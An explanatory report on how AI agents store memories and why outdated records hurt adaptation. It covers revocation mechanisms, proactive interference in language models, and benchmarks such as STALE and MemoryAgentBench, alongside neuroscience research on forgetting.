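# Forgetting and stale information in learning AI agents: why outdated memories block adaptation

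## How AI agents remember, and how a memory becomes stale

A memory can become invalid even if nobody contradicts it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a user who tells an AI assistant that they bike to work every day and asks what gear to buy. The assistant answers and stores a note that the user commutes by bicycle. Months later, the user writes that they broke a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. When they next ask for a commute plan for the week, the assistant sends cycling routes.

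An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools rather than only answering questions. The agents in this report are usually built on language models. Many agents now keep records of earlier sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. A stale memory is a record that was correct when the agent stored it but no longer is. The note in the example was correct when the assistant wrote it. An assistant with no memory would probably have done better, because it would have asked how the user gets to work and heard about the leg. The note still has some value, because the leg should heal and the user may be cycling again by summer.

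### Where an agent keeps its past

An agent can keep information from its past in its weights, its context, a memory store, or written rules and skills. These differ mainly in how long the information lasts and how hard it is to correct.

The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training sets and that usually stay fixed in use. They hold what the model learned in training, such as grammar, geography and how a software library worked when someone wrote its manual. Nobody can read a fact directly from the weights. Researchers can edit individual facts, but an edit can also change behaviour that nobody intended to change. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates weights as the hardest place to audit or delete from.

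The context is the text available to a model when it answers or acts, such as the conversation so far and the output of its tools. A user can correct the context by typing a sentence, but the correction does not last. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, every session begins with a fresh context. During a long session, the software may also condense the earlier conversation and drop an instruction that the user gave in passing.

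A memory store keeps records outside the model and carries them from one session to the next. It may be a database, a graph of linked facts or a plain folder of files. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a component for developers, uses a folder in which the agent can create, read, edit, rename and delete files. A standing instruction tells the model to look through that folder first. Old notes therefore enter the context before the agent has checked current conditions.

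Written rules are standing instructions. Users of Claude Code put them in a file that loads at the start of every session, and Anthropic suggests adding an entry when the agent makes the same mistake a second time. Skills are stored procedures, such as the steps for publishing a website. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) reports that an agent that meets a familiar problem retrieves the matching skill and executes it without slow reasoning. This saves time, but the agent loses a chance to notice that the steps no longer fit. Han and colleagues warn that procedures "abstract away the evidence that justified them."

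Many papers use names from psychology instead. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes a scheme in which working memory is the current context, episodic memory is dated past events, semantic memory is facts about the world, and procedural memory is learned skills and behaviours. The same information can be stored in more than one of these types. The cyclist's assistant might hold the original remark as an episode, the line "commutes by bike" as a fact, and a Monday routine that fetches the wind forecast as a procedure. The routine keeps running even if the user corrects the fact.

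### The life of one memory

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval, and write the whole loop as a few equations. At each step the agent receives an observation *o*, draws a signal *m* from its memory *M*, and chooses an action:

*a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*)

Here *Q* is the task and π is the agent's policy, which determines how it acts on what it observes. The world's next state depends on its current state and the agent's action. *M* changes only when the agent runs formation, which turns new material into candidate memories, or evolution, which merges, reconciles or discards them. The equations don't make *M* track the state of the world, so if the world changes and the agent doesn't update *M*, *M* no longer matches the world.

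This can happen to the cycling note at several points in the loop. When the assistant writes the note, it may shorten "I enjoy riding a bike to work every day" to "commutes by bike", which loses the date, the user's wording and any hint of how long such a habit tends to last. Han and colleagues recommend that systems distinguish durable facts from transient preferences, temporary states and uncertain observations, and that they record a source and a time. A time stamp helps, but age alone is weak evidence that a note is stale, since a ten-year-old note of someone's birthplace can still be correct. The assistant may also treat the broken leg as a one-off medical question and save nothing, in which case no later session will find a record that casts doubt on the cycling.

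A stored note stays the same while the user's circumstances change. Consolidation, which means rewriting many records into a shorter summary, rule or lesson, can make the note harder to question. When a dozen remarks become "keen cyclist, prefers active travel", a reader can no longer tell which remark the summary rests on. A provenance link, a pointer from a stored belief to the record behind it, would let the agent check that record, if it still exists. Claude Code, for example, deletes old session transcripts after a set period but exempts the agent's own notes, which Anthropic says stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. A note can therefore remain for years after the evidence for it has been deleted.

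Retrieval selects records from the memory store and places them in the context. Many systems select by similarity. They convert the request and every record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then return the records whose numbers are closest to the request's. "Plan my commute" is close to "commutes by bike" and far from "broke a leg playing basketball". As Chao and colleagues point out, such a search may therefore return the old memory and miss the injury. Preferring the newest record on the subject would not help, because the cycling note is the newest record about commuting. The researchers call this an implicit conflict, in which a later observation invalidates an earlier memory without explicitly contradicting it.

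Even if the search returns both notes, the model still has to work out that a person with a broken leg will not be cycling this week. Neither note contains this conclusion, and the model has to reach it while answering a question about travel times.

An agent often starts revising its memory after a user complains. If the user replies that they can't ride, the agent has to find every affected record and change it. In Anthropic's memory tool, the command for replacing text fails unless the agent quotes the old text exactly. If the agent inserts a new line instead, the old one remains. Updating the cycling note would be better than deleting it. The new version should say that the user normally cycles but can't at the moment, with a reminder to ask again in a couple of months.

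### Wrong answers and restrictions that nobody tests

When the agent suggests cycling routes based on a stale memory, the user can see the mistake and object, which gives the agent the information it lacked. People sometimes overlook errors, and some errors do damage before anyone can object, but acting on a stale memory at least exposes it to correction.

A learned restriction is a rule or habit of not doing something, which the agent acquired from experience or inherited from earlier records. It offers no such chance for correction. For example, an agent tries a booking service, gets an error because the service is down for maintenance, and writes a note not to use it. By the next morning the service works again, but the agent reads its note and completes the task by a slower route. Because it never calls the service, it never gets the reply that would prove the note wrong. In terms of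 the loop above, the observation that would correct *M* can only follow an action that *M* rules out. Worse, every task the agent completes by the slower route looks like support for the rule.

Animals get into the same position. Richards and Frankland (2017), in *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, describe a standard test in which an experimenter places a rat in the lit half of a two-part box. Rats prefer the dark, so the animal soon crosses over and receives a shock to the feet. Afterwards it is reluctant to cross, and if the shock was strong, the avoidance can last for weeks. If the experimenter switches off the current on the second day, a rat that stays in the light cannot find out. With weaker shocks, rats in one experiment avoided the dark side an hour after training but not a day after. A rat that has forgotten the shock will walk in and discover whether the floor is safe.

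An agent can't retry everything it has learned to avoid, because a restriction may still be valid. For example, it shouldn't delete a customer database to test whether the rule against doing so still applies. When a restriction comes from a person with the authority to impose it, the agent has to find out whether that person has lifted it, because an action can succeed without being permitted.

Counting wrong answers will detect the harm in the cycling routes example but not in the booking service example, where the harm is that the agent never saw better results.

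### Interference, and what forgetting is for

Psychologists use the term proactive interference when older information disturbs the recall or use of newer information. Someone who moves the cutlery to a new drawer will keep opening the old one for days, but a guest who never knew the old arrangement can find the forks after being told once. John Bergström studied this effect as early as 1892 by having people sort cards into piles and then changing where the piles went, which slowed the sorting.

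Richards and Frankland, two neuroscientists in Toronto, argue that memory exists to guide good decisions, and that preserving the past faithfully is useful only so far as it serves that purpose. They therefore disagree with the common view that forgetting is a defect of memory. They cite Patient S., studied by the Soviet neuropsychologist A. R. Luria, who remembered events in great detail but struggled to generalize across them. He could forget something only by willing himself to.

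Richards and Frankland argue that forgetting is useful because the world changes and is noisy, rather than because it frees up room in the brain. The human brain has roughly 80 to 90 billion neurons, and computational estimates suggest that if a tenth of them were set aside for particular events, they could reliably store about a billion memories. Forgetting weakens outdated information that would otherwise steer behaviour. It also removes accidental detail, so that what remains applies to new cases. For example, when a city dweller's favourite restaurant moves, a fading memory of the old address makes it easier to learn the new one, and a general sense of where restaurants cluster helps to predict where the next will open.

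Much of the animal evidence comes from reversal learning, in which experimenters teach an association and then reverse it. In one experiment, researchers taught flies that one odour came with a shock and another did not, then switched the two. When the researchers blocked Rac1, a protein that promotes forgetting, flies remembered the first lesson longer and did worse after the switch. Flies with extra Rac1 activity forgot sooner and did better.

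Epp and colleagues (2016), in *Neurogenesis-mediated forgetting minimizes proactive interference*, report a similar pattern in mice. They taught the mice the position of a platform in a water maze, then gave 24 of them a running wheel for four weeks and kept another 24 without one. Running increases the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. The runners remembered the old position less well and learned a new position more easily. The same group ran a further experiment, with pairings of odours and surroundings, to test whether such mice are just better learners. Richards and Frankland report that mice with more new neurons had an advantage when the new pairings contradicted the old ones, but not when the pairings were unrelated.

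In *Adult neurogenesis mediates forgetting of multiple types of memory in the rat*, running also caused forgetting, but the runners were no more accurate than other rats after the reversal. They were faster, and their repeat attempts after errors fell more sharply over successive days. The researchers suspect that the memory tests before the reversal had let the rats relearn the original associations. That is plausible, but the evidence for a gain in accuracy is still weaker than the evidence for forgetting.

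Richards and Frankland draw on a model by Brea and colleagues of how flies choose actions when the rewards for those actions change. In the model, gradual forgetting earned the most reward, and the best rate of forgetting depended on how often the world changed. If a certain kind of fact has a 1% chance of changing on any given day, a record of it has about an even chance of being out of date after 69 days. At 0.1% a day, that takes 693 days, or nearly two years. A commuting habit and a home address therefore need quite different rates of forgetting, but an agent seldom knows in advance how often either kind of fact changes.

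### Stability against plasticity

Wiping the memory store every night would remove useful memories along with stale ones. The assistant would never send the cycling routes, but it would also forget that the user has a nut allergy, ask the same questions every Monday and repeat the error that wasted somebody's afternoon last week.

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning new things, and stability is its ability to preserve what it has learned. *The brain in motion*, a review of how brains update memories, describes the "stability-plasticity dilemma" as a necessary compromise between the two. The dilemma is hardest to manage when many memories share the same connections. New learning changes connections that old memories depend on and can destroy those memories, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Making the connections resist change protects the old memories but also makes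 new learning harder.

A memory store outside the model seems to avoid this, since adding a file leaves every other file intact. Richards and Frankland accept that networks with external memory cast doubt on how general the dilemma is, but add that discarding outdated information may still be useful in a changing environment, whatever the memory's capacity. In an agent with a memory store, old and new notes compete in the context instead, both for limited space and for influence over a single answer. An old record does little harm until it is loaded into the context, where it can determine what the model does next.

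The agent therefore has to choose what to retain and what to retrieve, and the easy criteria are unreliable. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files periodically if nothing has accessed them in a long time. This keeps a folder manageable, but how often a note is used doesn't show whether it is still true. A note about a drug allergy may go unread for a year and still be correct when it is needed, while the agent makes a mistake every Monday by relying on the outdated cycling note.

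Brains appear to forget different kinds of memory at different rates. Richards and Frankland cite evidence that memories of particular events fade faster than general knowledge, and they suggest that certain emotional memories may be protected from forgetting because they help an animal survive. But this protection also keeps a rat out of the dark compartment where it was shocked, even after the current is off.

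## A memory store that retires nothing: when remembering is worse than not remembering

An append-only memory adds records and never retires any. This design is simple and preserves a full history for anyone who later wants to know why the agent acted as it did. But when the world changes, outdated records stay available and the agent may act on them. In tests reported in *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), an agent with an append-only memory sometimes did worse than the same agent with no memory.

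### A task stream in which the right tool changes

In the main experiment, an agent works through 160 tasks in four phases of 40. A hidden rule determines which tool succeeds on each kind of task, and the agent isn't told when the rule changes. For each task, the agent checks its memory, picks a tool and then learns whether the tool worked.

In the stable phase the rule is constant, so a tool that worked once works again. The light-drift phase adds minor variation, but the stored lessons remain correct. In the full-reversal phase the rule changes, so the tasks look much the same but the tool that used to succeed now fails and a different one succeeds. In the return phase the old rule applies again. The experiment used 50 randomly generated versions of this stream.

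They then repeated the experiment with real data files, which the agent had to process using real software libraries. During the reversal, a different library became the right one for CSV files, while the JSON tasks stayed the same as a control. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed during full reversal.

| What the agent does with its memory | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|
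| Stores nothing | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Keeps every record (append-only) | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Overwrites the old value (last write wins) | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Clears everything after a failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| Revokes contradicted records | 0.950 | 0.950 |

The append-only agent did well in the first two phases. In the reversal, it completed 21% of the simulated tasks, against 31% for the agent that stored nothing. Neither agent knew the right tool, but only the append-only agent had records that led it to the wrong one. Agents that ranked their stored records by relevance or age also stayed near 21%.

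Clearing the whole memory after a failure raised the score to about 0.8, so most of the damage came from keeping the old record available. Zhou and colleagues also tested an agent that cleared its memory exactly when the rule changed, which a real agent couldn't know. It scored only 0.812 because after each reset it fell back on the same weak default choices as the agent without a memory. Revocation, which removes a contradicted record from retrieval but keeps it in an archive, did better than either kind of reset.

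Revocation slightly lowers performance outside the reversal phase. Its average lead over append-only memory across all four phases was 0.167, but the reversal phase alone contributes 0.185 (0.740 divided by four). Append-only memory must therefore have led by about two percentage points on average in the other three phases. This is probably because a revoking memory needs several confirmations before it relies on a new record, and has to relearn the old tool in the return phase.

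### Why overwriting did not help

The "last write wins" rule keeps one value for each subject and replaces it whenever a new value arrives. It scored exactly the same as append-only memory, even though it should have removed the outdated tool.

This happened because this version recorded only successes. Suppose the memory holds "CSV files: use library A" when the reversal begins. The agent uses A and fails, but the failure doesn't change the record, so the agent uses A again for the next CSV file. Only a success with library B would replace the record, and the agent never tries B because it follows the record. The agent without a memory chooses afresh each time and sometimes picks B.

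This resembles the case of the booking service that an agent kept avoiding after one outage. In both cases the record prevents the action that would correct it, although here it leads the agent to use something rather than avoid it. This agent also fails visibly on every task, but its memory has no way to store that evidence. If the memory also recorded failures and dropped a tool after a few of them, the agent would no longer be stuck, but that would already be a simple form of revocation.

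### When memory does more harm than good

To put a number on the damage, Zhou and colleagues define a memory pollution index. If *S*₀ is the success rate without memory and *S* is the success rate with it, then

pollution index = (*S*₀ − *S*) / *S*₀

For append-only memory in the simulated reversal, the index is (0.309 − 0.210) / 0.309, or about 0.32, so the agent succeeded roughly a third less often than it would have without a memory. The index with real files is also 0.32. A negative index means that memory helped, and revocation scores about −2.1 because it roughly tripled the success rate.

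The index is a ratio, so it depends on how often the agent would succeed without memory. A loss of ten percentage points gives an index of about 0.32 if that success rate is 31%, but only 0.11 if it is 90%. A developer would therefore need to look at the success rates as well.

The same researchers also derive a condition for when an append-only memory becomes harmful. Let *e* be the agent's error rate without memory. If every record in the store were current, memory would lower the error rate by some benefit *b*, to *e* − *b*. Now add a stale value. The agent retrieves it with probability ξ and, having retrieved it, follows it with probability η. Following it gives a wrong answer by definition, so the error rate becomes

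*e* − *b* + ξη

This is higher than *e* whenever ξη > *b*. Memory does net harm when the chance of retrieving the stale value, multiplied by the chance of following it, exceeds the benefit of the entries that are still current.

For example, suppose an assistant's current notes raise its success rate by 25 percentage points, but it retrieves an outdated note for 80% of requests and follows it half the time. The outdated note lowers the success rate by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, or 40 points, so the assistant would do 15 points better with no memory. If better retrieval reduced the 80% to 40%, the loss would be 20 points and the memory would be worth keeping.

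The results of the simulated reversal break down the same way. The error rate was 0.691 without memory and 0.050 with revocation, so a memory free of stale records lowered it by 0.641. With append-only memory the error rate was 0.790, so keeping the stale records raised it by 0.740 compared with revocation. Because that increase was larger than the reduction, append-only memory had an error rate about 0.10 higher than no memory at all.

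The formula assumes that the agent would have been right if it had not followed the stale value. If it would have been wrong on some of those tasks anyway, the loss from the stale value is less than ξη. The condition also covers only a single subject with one old value and one new one, so it doesn't apply directly to answers that combine several facts.

### How revocation works

The mechanism, which the researchers call TEPA, stores each lesson as a "precedent". A precedent has a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value, which is what it claims. In the tool experiments the key combines the type of task, its subject area and the kind of input, and the value is the tool that worked. Each precedent also has a count *s* of observations that support it, a count *f* of observations that conflict with it, a state and a creation time. The agent goes through these steps for every task:

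1. It retrieves the active precedents whose key matches the task, and acts.
2. It extracts a key and a value from what it observes afterwards.
3. It compares this value with every active precedent under the same key. A match adds one to *s* and a mismatch adds one to *f*. Precedents under other keys do not change.
4. It checks whether to revoke a contradicted precedent. One test estimates the chance that the precedent still holds as *q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2), and revokes it if *q* is below 0.3 after at least five observations. The other test considers only recent outcomes, and revokes the precedent if fewer than 34% of them were successes, once there are at least three.
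5. It moves a revoked precedent to the archive. Ordinary retrieval no longer returns it, but a developer can still inspect it.
6. Once a new value has three supporting observations, the agent makes it a candidate, and activates it if its *q* is at least 0.6. Three supports and no conflicts give *q* = 4/5, which is enough. An archived value that starts working again can return in the same way.

The second test in step 4 matters because a long record of success makes a precedent hard to remove. If a tool has worked 40 times, *q* starts at 41/42 and takes 95 failures in a row to fall below 0.3, but the reversal phase has only 40 tasks. The second test uses recent outcomes, so it can act much sooner. With a window of three outcomes, one success followed by two failures gives a success rate of 33%, and the agent revokes the precedent after the second failure.

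Varying the mechanism's thresholds and settings had little effect on performance. The main exception was a larger window of recent outcomes, which made the agent slower to adapt, presumably because it held more of the old successes. Removing revocation lowered the score from 0.950 to 0.211, about the same as append-only memory.

Revocation differs from deletion because the archive keeps revoked precedents. If the old tool works again, or if the agent revoked a precedent by mistake, someone can see what the agent used to believe and what contradicted it. Revocation also affects only one key at a time, whereas an agent that clears its whole memory after a failure with CSV files loses what it knew about JSON files too.

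### What the drift tests leave out

In the tool experiments, a deterministic program made the choices instead of a language model, so that differences in score would come from the memory alone. This is a reasonable way to isolate the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often a language model follows a stale record when a newer one is next to it.

The score of 0.950, or about two failures in 40 tasks, is also probably too optimistic. An agent that has just dropped the old tool and doesn't know the new one should succeed about 31% of the time, like the agent without a memory, and would on average fail about twice more before its first success. The agent with the revoking memory must therefore have learned about the new tool very quickly. Perhaps the evidence after each task included the name of the tool that would have worked, or the light-drift phase had already introduced it. A real agent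 often gets only an error message and would take longer to adapt.

The keys were also clean. Fixed rules extracted them from structured records, so observations about the same subject could always be matched. This is harder in conversation, where a program has to work out that "I've gone off dairy" concerns the same subject as "usual order: flat white". Zhou and colleagues tested how much key errors matter by corrupting some of the keys. The score during reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.908 with 5% of keys wrong, to 0.886 with 10% wrong, and to 0.777 with 20% wrong, which is still far above the score of the agent without a memory.

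The results were less encouraging in a test of user preferences, where new feedback contradicts a user's old profile. During the reversal, an agent with append-only memory scored 0.138, while one with no memory scored 0.837. The best variant of TEPA adds three trials before it activates a new precedent. They check whether the precedent helps where it should, whether it does harm where it should not apply, and whether it affects unrelated subjects. This variant scored 0.872 during the reversal and 0.910 over the whole stream.

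Over the whole stream, however, its lead over the agent without a memory was 0.002, well within the margin of error. This machinery prevented the harm that memory had introduced but did not make memory useful. The test may understate what memory can do, because recent feedback determined the right answer and an old profile had little to add. Real users also have lasting needs, such as avoiding nuts because of an allergy, that they would not want to repeat every week. And they change their preferences without giving any feedback that contradicts the old ones, which is a harder problem.

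### Obsolete facts in front of a language model

The fact-consolidation task in MemoryAgentBench, a set of memory tests for agents, was designed to measure how often language models follow a stale value when the correct one is also present. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) built the task, described in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, from pairs of statements in which the first is true and the second contradicts it. They numbered the statements and joined them into long lists. The agent reads a list in pieces and is told that a higher number means a newer fact. It must then answer questions from the newest facts, even where these are false in the real world.

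A single-hop question needs one fact, such as the country where a tool was created. Asking where a person's spouse died is a multi-hop question because the answer depends on several facts. The lists run from about 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. According to *MoM* (2026), the shortest list contains 455 facts and the longest 18,332, and later statements replace earlier ones for 55% to 63% of the subjects.

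GPT-5-mini, the best model that Hu, Wang and McAuley tested, answered 78% of single-hop questions and 28% of multi-hop questions correctly at the longest length. GPT-4o-mini scored 45% on single-hop questions when given as much of the list as fit in its context. Most dedicated memory systems built on the same model did worse, including MemGPT with 28%, Mem0 with 18% and Zep with 7%. The ranking is rough because some of these systems received the text in larger pieces than others, but adding a memory system clearly did not solve the problem.

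Last write wins, which failed in the tool experiments, does well here. The list states each new value outright, so the agent doesn't have to discover it by trying something. On the shortest list, Zhou and colleagues found that the agent answered 89% of single-hop questions correctly with either last write wins or revocation, and 58% with append-only memory. But removing records is not always safer than keeping them. On the longest list, the agent answered none of the questions correctly with revocation and 35% with append-only memory. The researchers attribute this reversal to the difficulty of selecting records from a very long history.

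Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, used the same task to isolate the effect of a single obsolete fact. They selected the 74 questions on the shortest list for which an older, conflicting statement exists. For each question, they tested a model with two sets of four statements. One set contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The other replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete one. Both sets were therefore about the same length and contained the right answer.

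Two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, answered every question correctly when the current statement appeared with only unrelated ones. When the obsolete statement was also present, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, 41 from the smaller model and 9 from the larger, the model gave the obsolete value. Both conditions included the instruction that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

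In these results, η, the chance that the agent follows a stale record once it has retrieved it, was about 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.12 for Qwen3-14B. Suppose again that an assistant's current notes add 25 points and that it retrieves an outdated note for 80% of requests. The outdated notes would subtract 44 points with the smaller model and 10 with the larger, so the same memory store would make the smaller model worse overall and the larger one better.

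On the fact-consolidation task, though, even a memory containing obsolete facts was better than none. Without any of the statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered none of the 74 questions correctly, because the right answers were invented. Given both the obsolete and the new statement, it answered 33 correctly. The benefit *b* was too large for the stale fact to cancel. Whether an agent would be better off without its memory therefore depends on how well it would do by other means. For many questions about a user's life, it could do well by asking the user.

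Retrieving more evidence lowered accuracy. Poikarayil and colleagues used a keyword search to select statements from the full list. When they raised the limit from 64 tokens (about four statements) to 512 tokens (about 34), accuracy over all 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%. The retrieved text always included both the newest statement and the obsolete one, so the extra text made an existing conflict harder to resolve. On a longer list of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% to 58%.

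The obsolete facts in this test are true in the real world, which gives them an unusual advantage. One updated list gives the official language of Japan as Swedish and the capital of France as Harare. A model that answers "Japanese" or "Paris" may be relying on its training rather than on an older line in the list. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations, and suggest reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names. A user's old address is not in the model's weights, so it may be less likely to override the new one.

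*Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) splits the work into two stages. A language model first turns the retrieved text into a structured list of candidate answers, then a program or a model applies the rule for choosing among them. On the longest list, this method reached 82% on single-hop questions with GPT-4o-mini and 93% with GPT-4o. Whether a program or a model applied the rule made little difference. Most of the gain came from finding the evidence and judging it in separate steps. The method depends on explicit version numbers, and it did not improve results on another test of long conversations.

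### How errors grow with the number of updates

A single old value is a mild case, but an agent that records a user's weight every morning or a delivery's status every hour accumulates hundreds of them. Wang and Sun (2025) studied this problem in *Unable to Forget* by adapting a test of proactive interference from psychology.

The researchers gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art", "tools" and "landform". Each category received between 3 and 400 values in turn, and updates to different categories were mixed together. At the end, the model had to state the latest value of every category. If "visual art" went from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat to seascape, the right answer was seascape. They drew the values at random from lists of words, so a model's training gave it no reason to prefer an older one.

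Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates lowered it by about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 200. Most medium-sized models started with perfect scores and reached zero by 400 updates. The largest models declined more slowly. Among models with published sizes, more parameters predicted better resistance, but a longer context window did not.

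The kind of error also changed. With few updates, wrong answers were usually values from just before the latest one. As updates accumulated, they came from further back. With the most updates, models often returned values that had never appeared in the stream or gave no value at all, although many errors were still values from the first few updates.

A longer stream is also harder to read, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. All 46 categories still received updates, but the number the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46. Text length alone therefore can't explain the decline.

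Telling the models to forget helped little. The researchers inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" shortly before the final updates. At 100 updates, this improved accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and many of the remaining errors clustered around the instruction. People do better in comparable experiments. Their accuracy levels off as old items accumulate, and they can deliberately set aside information when asked.

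One trick that did work was to insert a fake exchange, in which a user asks for the current values and an assistant answers, before a new request with the remaining updates. This break made the earlier updates look like part of a finished task, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. But the break reduced the influence of everything before it, including anything the agent still needed.

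### Newer models

Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used a similar design with 39 models, some of them newer, and found the same decline. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. In 56% of the errors, the model gave an earlier value from the right category. Only 0.2% of the errors were invented values, far fewer than Wang and Sun's account would suggest.

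Individual models differed widely from these averages. Chattaraj and Raj summarize each model's accuracy across all loads in a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, Gemini 2.5 Pro 124 and GPT-5 99. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 22 on the latest values, although it was almost perfect at recalling the first value of each category. Contrary to Wang and Sun's result, model size did not significantly predict resistance in this larger group.

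Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found that some recent models have largely overcome the simple form of the problem. Each test listed 256 old values of one item, such as the storage bin for a parcel, then gave the current value, and later repeated one of the old values, marked as obsolete. In 36 such tests, GPT-4o returned an old value 32 times even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right all 36 times, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was right 34 times.

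GPT-5's perfect result here is consistent with its middling score in Chattaraj and Raj's test, which required it to report 46 categories at once. Here it had to report only one item and had room for several thousand tokens of reasoning. Looking up one fact at a time is easier for an agent than summarizing everything it knows about a user.

Smaller models fail by selecting an old value even though their internal state still encodes the new one. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal state, to identify the current value. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old answer, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 85%.

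They explain this with a simplified model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier parts of its text. If the current value has weight *w* and each of *k* old values has weight 1, the chance of selecting the current one is *w* / (*w* + *k*). With *w* = 2, the current value is selected two times in three when there is one old value, but only one time in five when there are eight, because together they outweigh it. So with every update to an append-only store, the agent becomes more likely to select an outdated value, even if it always retrieves the newest record.

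Labelling old values as obsolete helps less than removing them, at least in weaker models. Guo and colleagues placed a sentence stating that a value was "no longer current" either far from the question or close to it. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 15% of answers when the sentence was far away and in 37% when it was close. GPT-4o gave none in either case. A memory system that retrieves the full history with notes about what has expired may therefore work with one model but mislead another.

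Shifting Qwen2.5-3B's attention from the old values to the current one as it answered corrected 678 of its 711 old-value errors and left nearly all of its correct answers unchanged. This method requires access to the model's internals and a program that already tracks which value is current. Repeating the current value just before the question worked even better for Qwen2.5-3B, but less well for the Llama models.

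Stronger models still fail when each update depends on earlier ones. In another test by Guo and colleagues, a log records 2,048 operations, many of which move parcels or software packages between 16 slots, and the model has to state what one slot contains at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Opus ran out of space before answering another 9, and its 13 wrong answers all named something that had been in the slot earlier. When the researchers replaced the log with a list of what each slot now contained, both models answered all 40 questions correctly. An agent that updates such a list as it works doesn't have to work out the current contents from the log, but can still keep the log for audits.

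## User preferences that change without being announced

In the tests so far, an outdated record was easy to identify in principle, because a tool stopped working or a statement with a higher number replaced one with a lower number. People seldom update an assistant this way. They mention a new flat or a diagnosis while asking about something else, and the assistant has to work out which of its notes no longer apply. The revocation method that Zhou and colleagues tested needs an explicit contradiction under the same key, so a note about a broken leg would not revoke a note about cycling to work, which has a different key.

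Chao and colleagues built the STALE test to measure how well assistants handle such changes. It has 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics, with three questions about each scenario. Every scenario places two short conversations in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. The first supports a belief about the user, and the second undermines it. The best language model they tested answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly.

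### What counts as an implicit conflict

In an implicit conflict, a later message combined with ordinary knowledge of the world makes an earlier belief invalid. The user never states this outright, for example by writing "I no longer cycle" or "actually, I take the bus now".

In a same-attribute conflict, both messages concern the same fact about the user. For example, someone says they live in Seattle and later mentions signing a lease and setting up utilities in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one part of the user's life invalidates a belief about another. The broken leg is a change in the user's health that rules out the cycling commute for a while.

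Some of the propagated conflicts are based on weak evidence. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later writes that extreme dry heat has driven a scorpion into the house. The assistant is meant to conclude that the user has left Portland, but they could also be on holiday. Asking the user would be more sensible than changing the address without saying so.

A language model wrote both messages in each scenario, and another model rejected pairs in which the contradiction was too obvious. Human experts then reviewed and edited the results. Because the cases were deliberately difficult, the scores don't measure how often assistants make such mistakes in ordinary use.

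### Three questions about one commute

The cycling example shows how the three kinds of question differ:

- A direct question asks whether the user still commutes by bicycle. The word "still" already hints that something may have changed.
- A presupposing question takes the old belief for granted, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The assistant has to challenge the premise.
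- A silent question mentions neither cycling nor the injury. The user just asks for a commute plan for the week, and the assistant has to apply the change unprompted.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for several of the systems. LightMem is an existing memory system, and CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, while the plain models received the chat history directly.

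| Conflict and question | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LightMem | CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute: direct | 30.0 | 35.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| Same attribute: presupposing | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Same attribute: silent | 11.0 | 29.0 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Propagated: direct | 9.5 | 9.0 | 42.0 | 69.0 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
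| Propagated: presupposing | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Propagated: silent | 1.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 55.0 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 8.7 | 15.7 | 31.3 | 55.2 | 17.8 | 68.0 |

Propagated conflicts were harder for nearly every system, and the kind of question mattered even more. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 92% of same-attribute changes when asked about them directly, but challenged only 30% of the questions that assumed nothing had changed. Qwen3.5-27B dropped from 76% to 4%.

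One reason may be that a presupposing question repeats the old belief just before the model answers. Guo and colleagues measured the effect of this repetition in conversations about meals, music and learning styles. When the user mentioned an old preference again shortly before the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave an outdated answer 75.5% to 94.5% of the time, compared with 16% in a similar condition without the repetition. Part of the difference came from ambiguous wording, since a user who mentions an old preference may have returned to it.

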